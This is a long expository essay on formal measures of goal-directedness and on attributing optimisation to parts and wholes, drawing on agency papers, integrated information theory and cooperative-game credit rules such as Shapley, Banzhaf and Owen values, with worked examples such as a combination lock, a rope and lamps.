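Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and can see which side the cheese is on. If it always goes to the cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts every move, and the mouse scores log₂ 1 − log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.28 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, though we could give that score a minus sign.

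This measure works well on the lock. A person who always picks the right one of eight positions scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits for the goal of opening it. The three people together always pick the right one of 512 combinations, so they score 9 bits, the sum of their separate scores. The glue has only one option, so it scores log₂ 1 = 0, and so does the bottle cap. A person's 3 bits do not depend on how reliable the others are, as long as the others sometimes set their dials correctly. If they never do, the person cannot affect whether the lock opens, so that person scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a part always scores 0 for a goal it cannot influence.

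Comparing a goal only with random guessing leaves out other rules that might predict the behaviour equally well. Suppose somebody works out the combination and calls out the positions to three helpers, who turn the dials without knowing what they are for. Each helper scores 3 bits for the goal of opening the lock, although "does as told" predicts their behaviour just as well. A comparison with devices could include that rule. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses another baseline. It takes two ways of generating behaviour at random, one more goal-directed than the other, and divides the probability of the observed behaviour under the more goal-directed one by its probability under the other.

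### Two switches and a rope

The lock is a favourable case, because the scores of parts and wholes need not add up. Suppose a lamp lights whenever two switches are in the same position. A hidden coin sets both switches up if it lands heads and both down if it lands tails.

Anyone who looks at one switch without knowing about the coin sees it up half the time and down half the time. No goal predicts this better than a random guess, so each switch scores 0 bits. Together, the switches have four options (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down). The goal of lighting the lamp predicts up-up and down-down with probability 1/2 each. Since the pair always does one of these two things, it scores log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit, even though each switch alone scores 0.

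Suppose two equally strong people are pulling on a rope, Alice always to the left and Bob always to the right, so the rope stays in the middle. If both pulled the same way, it would move that way. Alice has two options, and since Bob pulls right, she can only keep the rope from moving right by pulling left. The goal of having the rope further left predicts her choice with certainty, so she scores log₂ 1 − log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. Bob scores 1 bit for the opposite goal.

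Treated as one unit, Alice and Bob have four options, and they always choose the one where Alice pulls left and Bob pulls right. The rope would also stay in the middle if Alice pulled right and Bob pulled left. A goal that concerns only the rope's position must give these two options the same probability, so the one they choose gets at most 1/2. The best such goal, which neither of them has, is to keep the rope in the middle. It gives the pair log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit, not 2.

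Both results depend on how we describe the situation. If we allow goals about who pulls which way, the rope pair scores 2 bits. If we treat the coin as an input to each switch, the goal of lighting the lamp predicts that each switch will follow the coin as the other does, so each scores 1 bit. The pair still scores only 1 bit for that goal, because it could also have lit the lamp with both switches in the opposite position. The switches' combined score has gone from less than the pair's to more, although the lamp, the coin and the switches are the same as before.

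Treating two parts as one unit also assumes that they can coordinate. If we treat Alice and Bob as separate choosers who cannot coordinate, they can guarantee that the rope stays in the middle only if each always pulls in a fixed direction. Their joint score is then 2 bits, which equals the sum of their individual scores.

### The liver, and goals that fit too well

Filan's liver makes a large difference to his income, but the goal of a high income predicts the liver's behaviour much less well than the goal of good digestion does. Suppose the liver can release bile at four rates. Three would keep him well enough to work, but only one of those suits the meal he has just eaten, and the liver always picks that one. The goal of a high income gives each of the three acceptable rates a probability of 1/3, so the liver scores log₂(1/3) + 2 = 0.42 bits for that goal. The goal of good digestion predicts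 the exact rate, so the liver scores 2 bits for it.

MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. They widened an agent's goal from one square of a grid to four, using an optimal agent each time. The agent's score for this goal fell as the goal became easier, because more kinds of behaviour would have achieved it. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares and so seemed to be pursuing only those.

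They also prove that if a part affects a distant target only through a nearer one, the best goal about the nearer target scores at least as high as the best goal about the distant one. So if the liver affects income only through health, a goal about health explains its behaviour at least as well as a goal about income. But by the same reasoning, a goal about digestion does at least as well as one about health, and a goal about the chemicals the liver releases does at least as well as one about digestion. A part that always responds in the same way to the same inputs gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces.

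The main objection is that any behaviour fits some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a strong version of it. For any system without randomness, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. It is enough to suppose the system believes that it will lose all chance of success as soon as it does anything else. They describe this result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour alone, and as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues.

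One reply is to restrict the goals considered, and MacDermott and colleagues can exclude goals about a part's own actions. They also use the part's real surroundings, so nobody can defend a bad explanation by inventing strange beliefs for the part. But a restriction can also exclude the right goal, as it would if Alice and Bob cared about who pulls which way.

The other reply is to penalise complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior weight of 2^(−L) for a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down. A goal that takes 100 more bits to state than another must then make the behaviour 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable to get the same posterior weight. This handles contrived goals, because stating one takes about as many bits as fully describing the behaviour.

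The penalty is not neutral, however. In a general programming language, an interpreter can turn any goal into behaviour, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter to the description of its goal. Penalising computing time as well prevents this, but it can make everything look like an agent, because the planning in the agent hypotheses is not penalised. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. The length of a description also depends on who writes it. As one reply to Filan observed, a medical scientist can state simply what a liver does, while anyone else would find it simpler to say that it promotes health.

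Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that goes to some cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or only to claim it. A score shows how well a system fits the framework someone chose for describing it. They also consider two mice that can observe each other. To predict one mouse from its goal, we need to know what it expects of the other, which may depend on what the other expects of it, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This is a particular problem for attribution, because the members of a team constantly react to one another.

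### Allowing for ability and belief

A goal can also explain a part's behaviour poorly because the part lacks the skill to pursue it well. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares an agent's performance with the best it could have achieved given its abilities. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of those abilities and 0 if it performs no better than chance. An agent that judges heights poorly may still score 1 even if it fails to build the tallest possible tower of blocks.

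Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that moved through grid mazes one step at a time. Some mazes contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The instruction to reach the goal square therefore did not fully explain what the model did.

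The researchers then trained a small network to extract a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. Judged by behaviour alone, all of those moves would be evidence against the model having the goal, although it may have been pursuing the goal with a poor map.

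The recovered map may not be what guides the model, because its moves did not change when the researchers altered its activity in a single layer. The researchers could explain more moves by allowing several candidate positions for the model and the goal. But allowing more maps makes it easier to find one that fits any given move, so the beliefs attributed to a model, like the goals, can fit too well.

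### Optimising as a mechanical fact

Filan himself thinks agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He wants a definition that someone could apply by reading a program's source code, without running it. He argues that definitions based on prediction fail here, because anyone who has the code can compute exactly what the program will do, so ascribing a goal to it doesn't improve their predictions. Yet a search algorithm is still optimising even when somebody understands it. Orseau and colleagues would accept that their answer varies with the observer, since they set out to calculate a subjective probability, so the disagreement is over whether that probability is what we want to know.

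Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defends a mechanical definition on Filan's podcast, AXRP, under which an optimiser is a system that internally searches through possible plans or actions and selects among them by some objective. His main argument is that behaviour may not reveal the objective. Suppose we train a system on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. "Reach the exit" and "reach the arrow" predict the same moves, so they get the same score. If we put the system in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the two goals lead to different places. We might learn in advance which goal the system has by looking inside it.

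Filan replied in the interview that behaviour might be easier to reason about, because training selects networks mostly by their behaviour and we understand little about how they work inside. MacDermott and colleagues similarly think behavioural methods are more practical for now, though they grant that knowing a network's algorithm could reveal goals that hold up in new situations.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is always a goal to find inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for goals to be found like this. But these networks only sorted data points into classes and ran no internal search, so by Hubinger's definition they contained no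 optimiser. The experiment is better evidence against reading goals directly from weights than against the mechanical view.

The mechanical view is plausible for the lock, where the person who worked out the combination was searching and the three helpers were not. It is less plausible for AlphaGo's network, which plays strongly without looking ahead and would not count as an optimiser unless it carries out some hidden search. Filan also says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found a definition of the kind he wants. Without one, the mechanical view offers a rough idea of where in a system the optimising happens, but no way to work out how many bits each part should get.

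### A model that an observer ascribes

One possible sign of an optimiser is an internal model of its surroundings. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their theorem covered only some regulators. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers all of them, but in their version the model is something that an observer ascribes to the regulator.

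They start with an agent, an environment, and an observer who decides which combinations of agent and environment states are good. The agent is a good regulator if some of the good combinations form a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret the agent, in any given state, as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with the agent's state in that set.

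For example, a thermostat turns its heater on when the room is at 19 degrees and off when it is at 20. In each time step, the room either warms from 19 to 20 with the heater on or cools from 20 to 19 with it off. Only two combinations occur, "on, 19 degrees" and "off, 20 degrees", so an observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 when the heater is on and at 20 when the heater is off. These beliefs also update correctly. When the heater is on, the thermostat should expect 20 next, and it does switch to the state that stands for 20. The theorem shows that an observer can always assign beliefs in this way, because a set of combinations that the agent and environment never leave is the same thing as a set of beliefs that stay consistent with what happens.

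The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial because its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Since every good regulator has a model in this sense, having one cannot be what makes something an optimiser. Someone who agrees with Filan can answer that the difference between the doorstop and the detective is itself mechanical, because clues change the detective's internal state. Virgo and colleagues agree that the patterns that permit an interpretation are real, and deny only that the system alone determines which interpretation is correct.

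*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) prepared the way for this approach. It examines whether a system's physical behaviour is consistent with that of a rational agent with beliefs and goals, rather than whether attributing a goal to the system improves our predictions. Consistency is a much easier condition to meet than better prediction, so it cannot settle what deserves credit.

The regulator theorem cannot settle the question either, because its definition of regulation treats the agent and the environment alike, apart from a convention about who acts first. We could call the room the agent and say that it regulates the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept that an observer has to choose which system to treat as an agent and where to draw its boundary. They suggest that one might do without the observer by studying every possible way of dividing a system into agent and environment,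 or by looking for a numerical measure that ranks some divisions above others.

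## Whether any boundary is privileged

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can avoid the kind of choice that Virgo and colleagues leave to an observer. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which is close to what an optimisation score measures, and claim that any measurement of it is relative to a reference frame. A passenger on a train moves at 0 kilometres an hour relative to the seat and 100 relative to the ground, and neither speed is the true one. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how much a firm optimises without first fixing a frame.

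Other researchers think some boundaries are better than others, whatever an observer prefers. They propose formulas to find which candidate systems hold together best. If such a formula worked, it would settle whether to score the firm, the department or the engineer.

### The four choices in a frame

Abel and colleagues start from four properties that a system needs to have agency. They argue that we must choose a standard for each property before we can judge whether a system has it. A frame is the collection of these choices.

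- Individuality: the system is distinct from its surroundings. The frame has to include a boundary.
- Source of action: the system originates what it does. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls over because a wrecking ball hits it. The frame has to include the variables among which we look for causes.
- Goals: the system has aims that regulate what it does. The frame has to include a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, such as a rock's goal of rolling downhill.
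- Adaptivity: the system's outputs respond to its inputs. The frame has to include a rule about which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

Individuality comes first, because the other three properties belong to whatever the boundary encloses. Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If the person is feeling their way through a dark room, the stick works almost like a finger, but if they are examining it, it is an object like any other. The boundary of a learning program is ambiguous in the same way. We could draw it around the whole neural network and the random number generator it uses, or only around the network's last few layers.

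One could object that this is just a choice of what to measure. A person's weight also depends on whether we include the stick, but nobody concludes that weight is relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on individuality alone, since the other three properties depend on a frame too. Moving the boundary also causes trouble for optimisation that it does not cause for weight. We can add the weights of the person and the stick to get their combined weight, but the scores of two dials on the lock do not determine the score of the pair.

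### Where a learning agent ends

The best-developed evidence about individuality comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before their network processes it. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) points out that we can count the shrinking as part of either the environment or the agent. The program behaves the same either way, but the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that would earn the most reward on average, can change.

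A card game adapted from one of Jiang's examples shows how. A robot chooses one of two decks. The first deck is 90% red cards and the second is 60% red, and the rest are black. Someone holds the top card up to the robot's camera, which cannot tell red from black, and the robot earns a point for naming the card's colour.

If the camera is part of the robot, the environment shows a coloured card. The optimal policy is to name that colour, which wins every time, whichever deck the robot chooses. If the camera is part of the environment, the robot receives a grey card. The optimal policy is then to choose the first deck and say "red", which wins nine times in ten. Jiang therefore warns that demonstrations by an expert who can see the colours may be useless for training the robot, because the expert has no reason to prefer the better deck.

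Some quantities do not depend on the boundary. A robot that always chooses the first deck and says "red" earns 0.9 points on average wherever we draw the boundary, because we can measure this by letting it play and counting the points. As Jiang notes, the same holds for the expected reward of any fixed policy, averaged over the usual starting situations. The gap between that reward and the best possible reward does depend on the boundary. It is 0.1 points if the camera belongs to the robot and 0 if it does not. A method that assigns blame for this gap, such as that of Triantafyllou and colleagues, would therefore blame the robot only if the camera is counted as part of it. Someone deciding whether to buy a better camera needs to count it as part of the robot, while someone checking the robot's program needs to exclude it.

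The accuracy of a program's predictions also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose that two situations are equally likely, that one always gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and that the program predicts 0.5 in both. Every prediction is off by 0.5 if the difference between the situations is visible at the boundary, and exactly right if it is not. A standard theorem guarantees the program an average reward of at least 0.5 when the difference is hidden but only −0.5 when it is visible, even though the program has just one action available and cannot make a mistake.

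Jiang also considers an extreme boundary that treats the results of all future chance events as facts about the starting state. Nothing in the environment is then random, and almost everyone falls short of the optimal policy, which belongs to an agent that knows every result in advance.

### Agents that depend on the choice of variables

For the second property, Abel and colleagues rely on a method for finding agents by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

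In their main example, a mouse on a strip of ice can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. The experimenter changes where the cheese usually is, gives the mouse time to learn this, and checks whether it now goes left. The experimenter also needs to know whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, then it cared about position only as a way to get cheese.

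The method's result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model omits the cheese, the mouse seems to care about being on the right. If it omits the mouse's choice, the mouse's position becomes the decision. Kenton and colleagues accept this and call a choice of variables a frame.

Including a system's origins can also turn something that is not an agent into part of one. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent. Similarly, a trained network whose weights no longer change is usually not an agent by this test, but the network together with its training is.

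MacDermott and colleagues object that the method does not determine which variables count as mechanisms. It separates ordinary variables, such as where the mouse went this time, from mechanism variables, such as the rule by which it chooses. The same causal model of a mouse can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that includes them.

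The method also merges agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues consider a person and a robot that both try to satisfy the person's preferences, and their algorithm assigns every decision to a single agent. They regard this as a mistake caused by the example breaking one of their assumptions. The algorithm would presumably also merge three people whose only goal is to open the lock.

Once the experimenter has chosen the variables, experiments can still show that a model is wrong. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a learning system with two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. One plausible diagram treats only the critic as an agent, which implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward. Their method rules out that diagram because the actor changes its behaviour when the critic's predictions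 change.

### How far the argument goes

Any behaviour fits some goal, so we need a further principle to exclude trivial goals. Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what we count as a change. For example, a program that always gives the same reply to the same question is adaptive if a new reply to a new question counts as a change, but not if only a change in its rule for replying counts.

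Abel and colleagues call their case "purely philosophical" and give neither a precise definition of a frame nor a proof. Their examples show that the answer often changes with the frame, but not that all frames are equally good. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest we might prefer the one that gives the best predictions or explanations.

The later *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) describes frames more precisely by listing the choices its definition of an agent requires: what counts as outside, which large-scale patterns count as objects, how far ahead to look for effects, how long an object must stay stable, and which policy maintains the object. The policy is included because many objects would fall apart without maintenance. Two systems can be compared only if these choices match. The list makes the frame explicit within one theory, but it does not prove that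 every theory of agency needs one.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject definitions of agency that rely on an observer. They argue that predicting what a system does is different from finding the mechanism that makes it act, and that an observer's verdict will vary with the kind of agency the observer assumes. They instead look for laws inside the system, at the level of its beliefs and desires, that can start an action. However, they take the distinction between system and environment as given and explicitly set aside how a system determines its own boundary, so even if they are right about how actions begin, someone still has to decide where the system ends.

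### Keeping only the system with the highest value

The best-known rule for selecting a boundary comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began. It holds that a conscious system has definite borders. To find them, one calculates a value φ for every candidate set of parts, which measures how much the set does as a whole beyond what it would do if we cut it at its weakest point. The exclusion rule then keeps a set S only if

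φ(S) > φ(T) for every other set T that shares a part with S

The theory's own definition of φ is complicated, but a simplified version shows how the rule works. It uses the information that a set's present state gives about its next state, and subtracts what remains after we cut the set into two pieces, M and N:

φ(S) = the smallest value, over all cuts, of I(S now; S next) − I(M now; M next) − I(N now; N next)

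Three lamps change together once a second. Lamp A copies B's previous state, B copies A's, and C also copies B's. Each lamp starts on or off at random. A and B together have a φ of 2 bits, because their present states determine both of their next states, but neither lamp's present state gives any information about its own next state. If we add C, φ falls to 0, because we can cut C off without losing any information. B and C have a φ of 1 bit, since B determines C's next state. The exclusion rule keeps A and B and rejects the other sets, so C becomes part of the surroundings.

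Tononi and others have also used a maximum of this kind to find the cause of a single action. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated creatures that catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Up to eight on-off units control each creature. The researchers took the cause of each motor's state to be the set of sensors and internal units with the greatest causal strength one step earlier.

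In one step they describe, a sensor and one internal unit caused the first motor to stay off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The same sensor and two other internal units caused the second motor to switch on, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The creature's other sensor was wired to both motors but belonged to neither cause, although it belonged to a cause 17 steps later. So two causes may share a part if they have different effects, and a maximum can select different parts from one moment to the next. This makes the boundary too unstable for purposes such as paying an employee monthly.

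*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) also uses a maximum. It defines the best description of an agent as the choice of boundary and internal states that maximises both the paper's measure of intelligence and its measure of consciousness. But the two measures might peak at different boundaries, and then neither boundary satisfies the rule. It is also somewhat circular to measure a system's intelligence after choosing its boundary to maximise the result.

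### Individuals as carriers of information

Organisms replace their atoms but preserve their organisation, which suggests a different rule. Krakauer, Bertschinger, Olbrich, Flack and Ay developed it in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), which appeared in a journal in 2020. As *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) summarises the proposal, individuals are aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. If S is the candidate and E its environment, we can divide everything that determines the candidate's next state into two terms:

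I(S and E now; S next) = I(S now; S next) + I(E now; S next, given S now)

The first term is what the candidate itself carries forward, and the second is what the environment adds. A good individual has a large first term and a small second one. The table gives both terms for the lamps, along with the simplified φ.

| Lamps inside the boundary | Carried forward (bits) | Added by the environment (bits) | φ (bits) |
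|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules favour A and B over the other pairs, but the information rule does not distinguish that pair from the set of all three lamps. To select the pair, one would have to add a preference for smaller individuals.

Krakauer and colleagues also consider the information carried forward when we already know the environment's state, I(S now; S next, given E now). The two measures can give completely different results. Suppose a lamp and a switch outside it are each equally likely to be on or off, independently of each other. The lamp will be on next if it now differs from the switch, and off if it matches. The lamp's state alone carries 0 bits about its next state. Once we know the switch's position, the lamp's state determines its next state, so it carries 1 bit. Anyone using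 a rule to select boundaries therefore still has to choose a measure.

*Individuality from information and intervention* starts from a further difficulty, which is that two exact copies of an object contain the same information, so no measure of that information can tell them apart. One has to disturb each copy and see what follows. The paper studies patterns in cellular automata, which have no membranes to mark where a pattern ends. Individuals appear, split and merge as one varies a parameter, and a split counts for more if it persists over a wider range of that parameter. A boundary can therefore be more or less real, whereas under the exclusion rule it is either real or not.

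### Choosing a scale

Boundaries can also differ in scale. We can describe a computer by its circuits or by its operating system, and a firm by its employees' actions or by its quarterly sales. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed a measure that can favour the coarser description, which he calls causal emergence. We set the system to each of its possible states equally often and measure how much information the state we set gives about the next one:

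effective information = I(state that we set; next state)

If a coarser description has more effective information than the finer one, the causes at the coarser scale are in this sense stronger.

Suppose a dial has eight positions. It stays at position 8 once there, but from any other position it jumps at random to one of positions 1 to 7. At the fine scale, the effective information is 3 − (7/8) × log₂ 7 = 0.54 bits, because most settings leave the next position uncertain. At the coarse scale there are two states, "at 8" and "not at 8", each of which always leads to itself, so the effective information is higher, at 1 bit.

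This result depends largely on how often we set each state. We set the dial to position 8 half the time in the coarse calculation, but only one time in eight in the fine one. If we also set it there half the time in the fine calculation, and divided the rest equally among the other seven positions, that calculation would give 1 bit too. The coarse description therefore gives a higher value only if we accept equal weights at each scale.

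Another objection to such approaches, from Ohmura and colleagues, is that nobody can change a coarse state on its own. To set the dial to "not at 8", someone has to put it at a particular position, so it is unclear whether the coarse state caused the result.

In 2025 Hoel proposed a version that divides the credit among scales instead of giving it all to one. Each scale gets credit for what it adds to the finer ones. In a simplified calculation with two scales, we can divide each scale's effective information by the number of bits needed to name one of its states. This gives 0.54/3 = 0.18 for the eight positions and 1/1 = 1 for the two coarse states. The fine scale then gets 0.18 and the coarse scale gets the remaining 0.82.

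This improves on choosing a single winner, but it solves a different problem from attribution. A scale describes the whole system more coarsely or finely, whereas an employee is one part of a firm. Hoel's shares could measure how much of the firm's causal structure appears in its sales figures, but not how much one engineer contributed.

### One company and one employee

Suppose a firm wins a large contract because of a design by one of its engineers. The firm and the engineer overlap, so under the exclusion rule at most one of them can count, which prevents double counting. An engineer's brain is presumably far more integrated than the firm, so the firm would get no score. Yet a customer may reasonably want to know how well the firm performs, regardless of who works there. If the firm became slightly more integrated than any employee's brain, it would get a score and the whole staff would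 lose theirs, even if they did nothing differently.

The selected system also need not be the one that did the optimising. Three people at the lock who never communicate have a φ of 0 as a group, since each person's actions depend only on that person. But they open the lock with certainty, which scores 8.98 bits, and if the group is excluded, there is no rule for dividing that score among the three individuals.

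Optimisation can even reduce the information that a part carries forward. A dial that nobody touches keeps its position, so its present position gives 3 bits of information about its next one. If somebody always turns the dial to the right position, its earlier position no longer matters and gives 0 bits. The untouched dial looks like an excellent individual by this measure, although it does nothing to open the lock. This counts against using Krakauer and colleagues' measure to decide what gets an optimisation score, but not against their original aim of finding individuals in nature.

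Relativity avoids these results by keeping both the firm's score, in a frame where the firm is a unit, and the engineer's score, in a frame where each person is a unit. Its weakness is that the two scores may then be unrelated. Adding them counts the contract twice, and knowing only that they belong to different frames is not enough to check one against the other.

### Translating between frames

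A train passenger's speed differs when measured from the train and from the ground, but anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. Some writers on agency suggest that a theory of optimisation should likewise give consistent answers however we move the boundary. They compare this with quantum mechanics, in which a physicist may count a measuring device as part of either the system under study or the observer, and should get the same predictions. They also suggest looking at a kind of cellular automaton that Luke Schaeffer constructed, where controller and controlled are regions of the same grid and follow the same rules.

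Jiang achieves something like this for one agent. The analysis replaces values for individual situations with averages that use only the program's own predictions and data from the program's own experience. Moving the boundary changes neither, so the guarantee for the program that predicts 0.5 is the same in both descriptions. Jiang does not recommend always working this way, because assumptions that depend on a boundary are often easier to use. The method keeps the program fixed, so it covers a camera that could go on either side of the boundary, but not the step from one employee to a whole firm.

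For that step we need to know when several agents can also count as one, and *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions for this. It uses a theory in which agents act to make their observations less surprising, and it divides the points where each agent meets the world into those that face outwards and those that face other members of the group. When we treat the group as one agent, the inward-facing points become part of its interior. For example, an email from one engineer to another is an action by the sender, but if we treat their firm as the agent, the email is internal to it and something like a thought.

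Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, translate goals as well as variables. They treat a group as one agent if ascribing a goal to its joint actions predicts what it does, and if the simpler model faithfully summarises the detailed one. Roughly, changing something in the detailed model and then summarising should give the same result as summarising first and then making the corresponding change.

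In an actor-critic system, the actor's goal is to maximise the reward that the critic predicts, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so neither has the real reward as its goal. Together, they act as though they were maximising the real reward. Kenton and colleagues had offered both the two-agent and the one-agent diagram as accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues give an argument for why both can be. Jørgensen and colleagues also use their framework to measure how far different voting systems turn a set of voters into a collective agent. In some cases, whether a group counts as an agent still depends on which definition of rational behaviour is used.

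These translations specify which goal to ascribe to the larger agent, but not how its score relates to its members' scores. For the lock, we can find that relation in the table of expected scores for every set of dials. The single dials' removal scores are not enough, because they fix the expected score with two dials set but not with one, so the pair's removal score could have been anything from 7.875 to 9 bits. The two frames are consistent in the sense that we can calculate a dial's score and a pair's score from the same table, even though those scores fail the merging condition, which requires a pair's score to equal the sum of its members' scores.

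The same approach could work for a firm that groups its staff by department for one purpose and by project for another. Departments and projects overlap, but both are sets of employees, so one table with an entry for every set of employees would cover them. The smallest unit in that table would be the employee, so finding out how much of an engineer's score depends on a software assistant would require a new table that lists the assistant separately.

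## Whether nested and overlapping scores can be made consistent

A firm that scores employees to set their pay and departments to set their budgets would want the two levels to agree. If the scores of the four people in a department total 10 bits, the department should also score 10 bits. The merging condition requires this, but it conflicts with other requirements that are just as plausible.

### Three parts that need one another

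Suppose a result is worth 1 bit and happens only if three parts all act. The table has a 1 for the three together and a 0 for every smaller set. A proposed rule works out each part's share from this table alone, and is supposed to satisfy completeness, equal treatment and the merging condition.

1. The three parts are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. The shares sum to 1, so each part gets 1/3.
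2. Now list two of the parts as one. The new table has two parts, and the result still needs both. They are interchangeable, so each gets 1/2.
3. The merging condition says that the merged part must get what its members got, which is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. But it got 1/2, so no such rule exists.

The argument does not depend on the Shapley value, so it also applies to other formulas of the same kind. Redundant parts cause the same conflict. If any one of three thermostats can produce a result worth 3 bits, each gets 1 bit. If two of them are listed as one part, that part gets 1.5 bits, but the merging condition requires 2.

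Giving up completeness does not help, because a rule that keeps equal treatment and the merging condition must give the whole a score of zero. If each of the three necessary parts gets s bits, merging two of them makes a part with 2s, and equal treatment then gives the remaining part 2s as well. Merging these two gives the whole 4s, whereas merging all three original parts at once gives it 3s. Both routes end with the same one-part table, so 4s = 3s, which makes both s and the score of the whole zero.

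The conflict gives people a reason to describe themselves strategically. If a factory and its supplier are both necessary, each gets half the credit. If the factory lists its 99 workers separately, all of whom are necessary, the supplier's share falls to 1/100. Economists treat this as a way of manipulating the rule that divides the credit. Knudsen and Østerdal's *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (2005) considers players who merge into one or split into several smaller ones, and the 2012 journal version collects results on when a rule can and cannot prevent such manipulation.

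### The lock regrouped

The Shapley value averages what a part adds over every order of switching the parts on. It is complete and treats equal parts equally, so it must violate the merging condition in some cases, and the lock is one of them. The table gives the shares in bits when one person turns the first two dials.

| | Each dial listed separately | First two dials listed as one part |
|---|---|---|
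| First two dials | 5.99 | 4.98 |
| Third dial | 2.99 | 4.00 |
| Total | 8.98 | 8.98 |

About one bit has moved from one person to the other, although the lock and the people are the same. It comes from the 6.029 bits that only all three dials together can produce. The third dial gets a third of this amount, or 2.01 bits, when the list has three parts, and half, or 3.01 bits, when it has two. The shares of everything else stay the same.

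The Banzhaf index, which averages over sets instead of orders, comes closer to satisfying the merging condition. It gives each dial 2.49 bits, and it gives the first two dials 4.98 bits when they form one part, exactly twice as much. This holds for any two parts in any table, but not for three. The three dials' scores sum to 7.48 bits, while the whole lock, listed as one part, gets 8.98, because merging the first two dials also raises the third dial's score from 2.49 to 4.00.

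### Fixing the list or the grouping

The impossibility proof assumes that the rule uses only the table for whichever parts are on the list. One way to avoid the impossibility is to fix a single finest list of parts, divide the score among those, and define any group's score as the sum of its members' shares. The person with two dials then gets 5.99 bits, however anyone describes them. Scores for overlapping groups are also consistent. The first two dials have 5.99 bits, as do the last two, and subtracting the 2.99 bits of the dial they share from their sum gives 8.98, the score of the whole lock.

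The drawback is that somebody has to choose the finest list, and the choice affects every score. Suppose the third dial consists of a knob and a shaft, and turning it correctly needs both. If we list them separately, the knob and the shaft get 4.29 bits between them, while the other two dials fall from 2.99 bits to 2.35 each. A company's payroll provides a natural finest list of people. For a neural network, the list could contain neurons, individual weights, or groups of neurons that seem to do one job, and the groups may get different scores under each list.

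The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977, takes the grouping of the parts as an input. Like the Shapley value, it averages over orders, but only those that keep each group's members together. If the first two dials form a group, the third dial can come before both or after both, but not between them, which leaves four of the six orders. The third dial gets 4.00 bits and the others get 2.49 each, so the group members' scores now sum to the 4.98 bits that the group gets as a single part. The members' scores sum to the group's score for every table.

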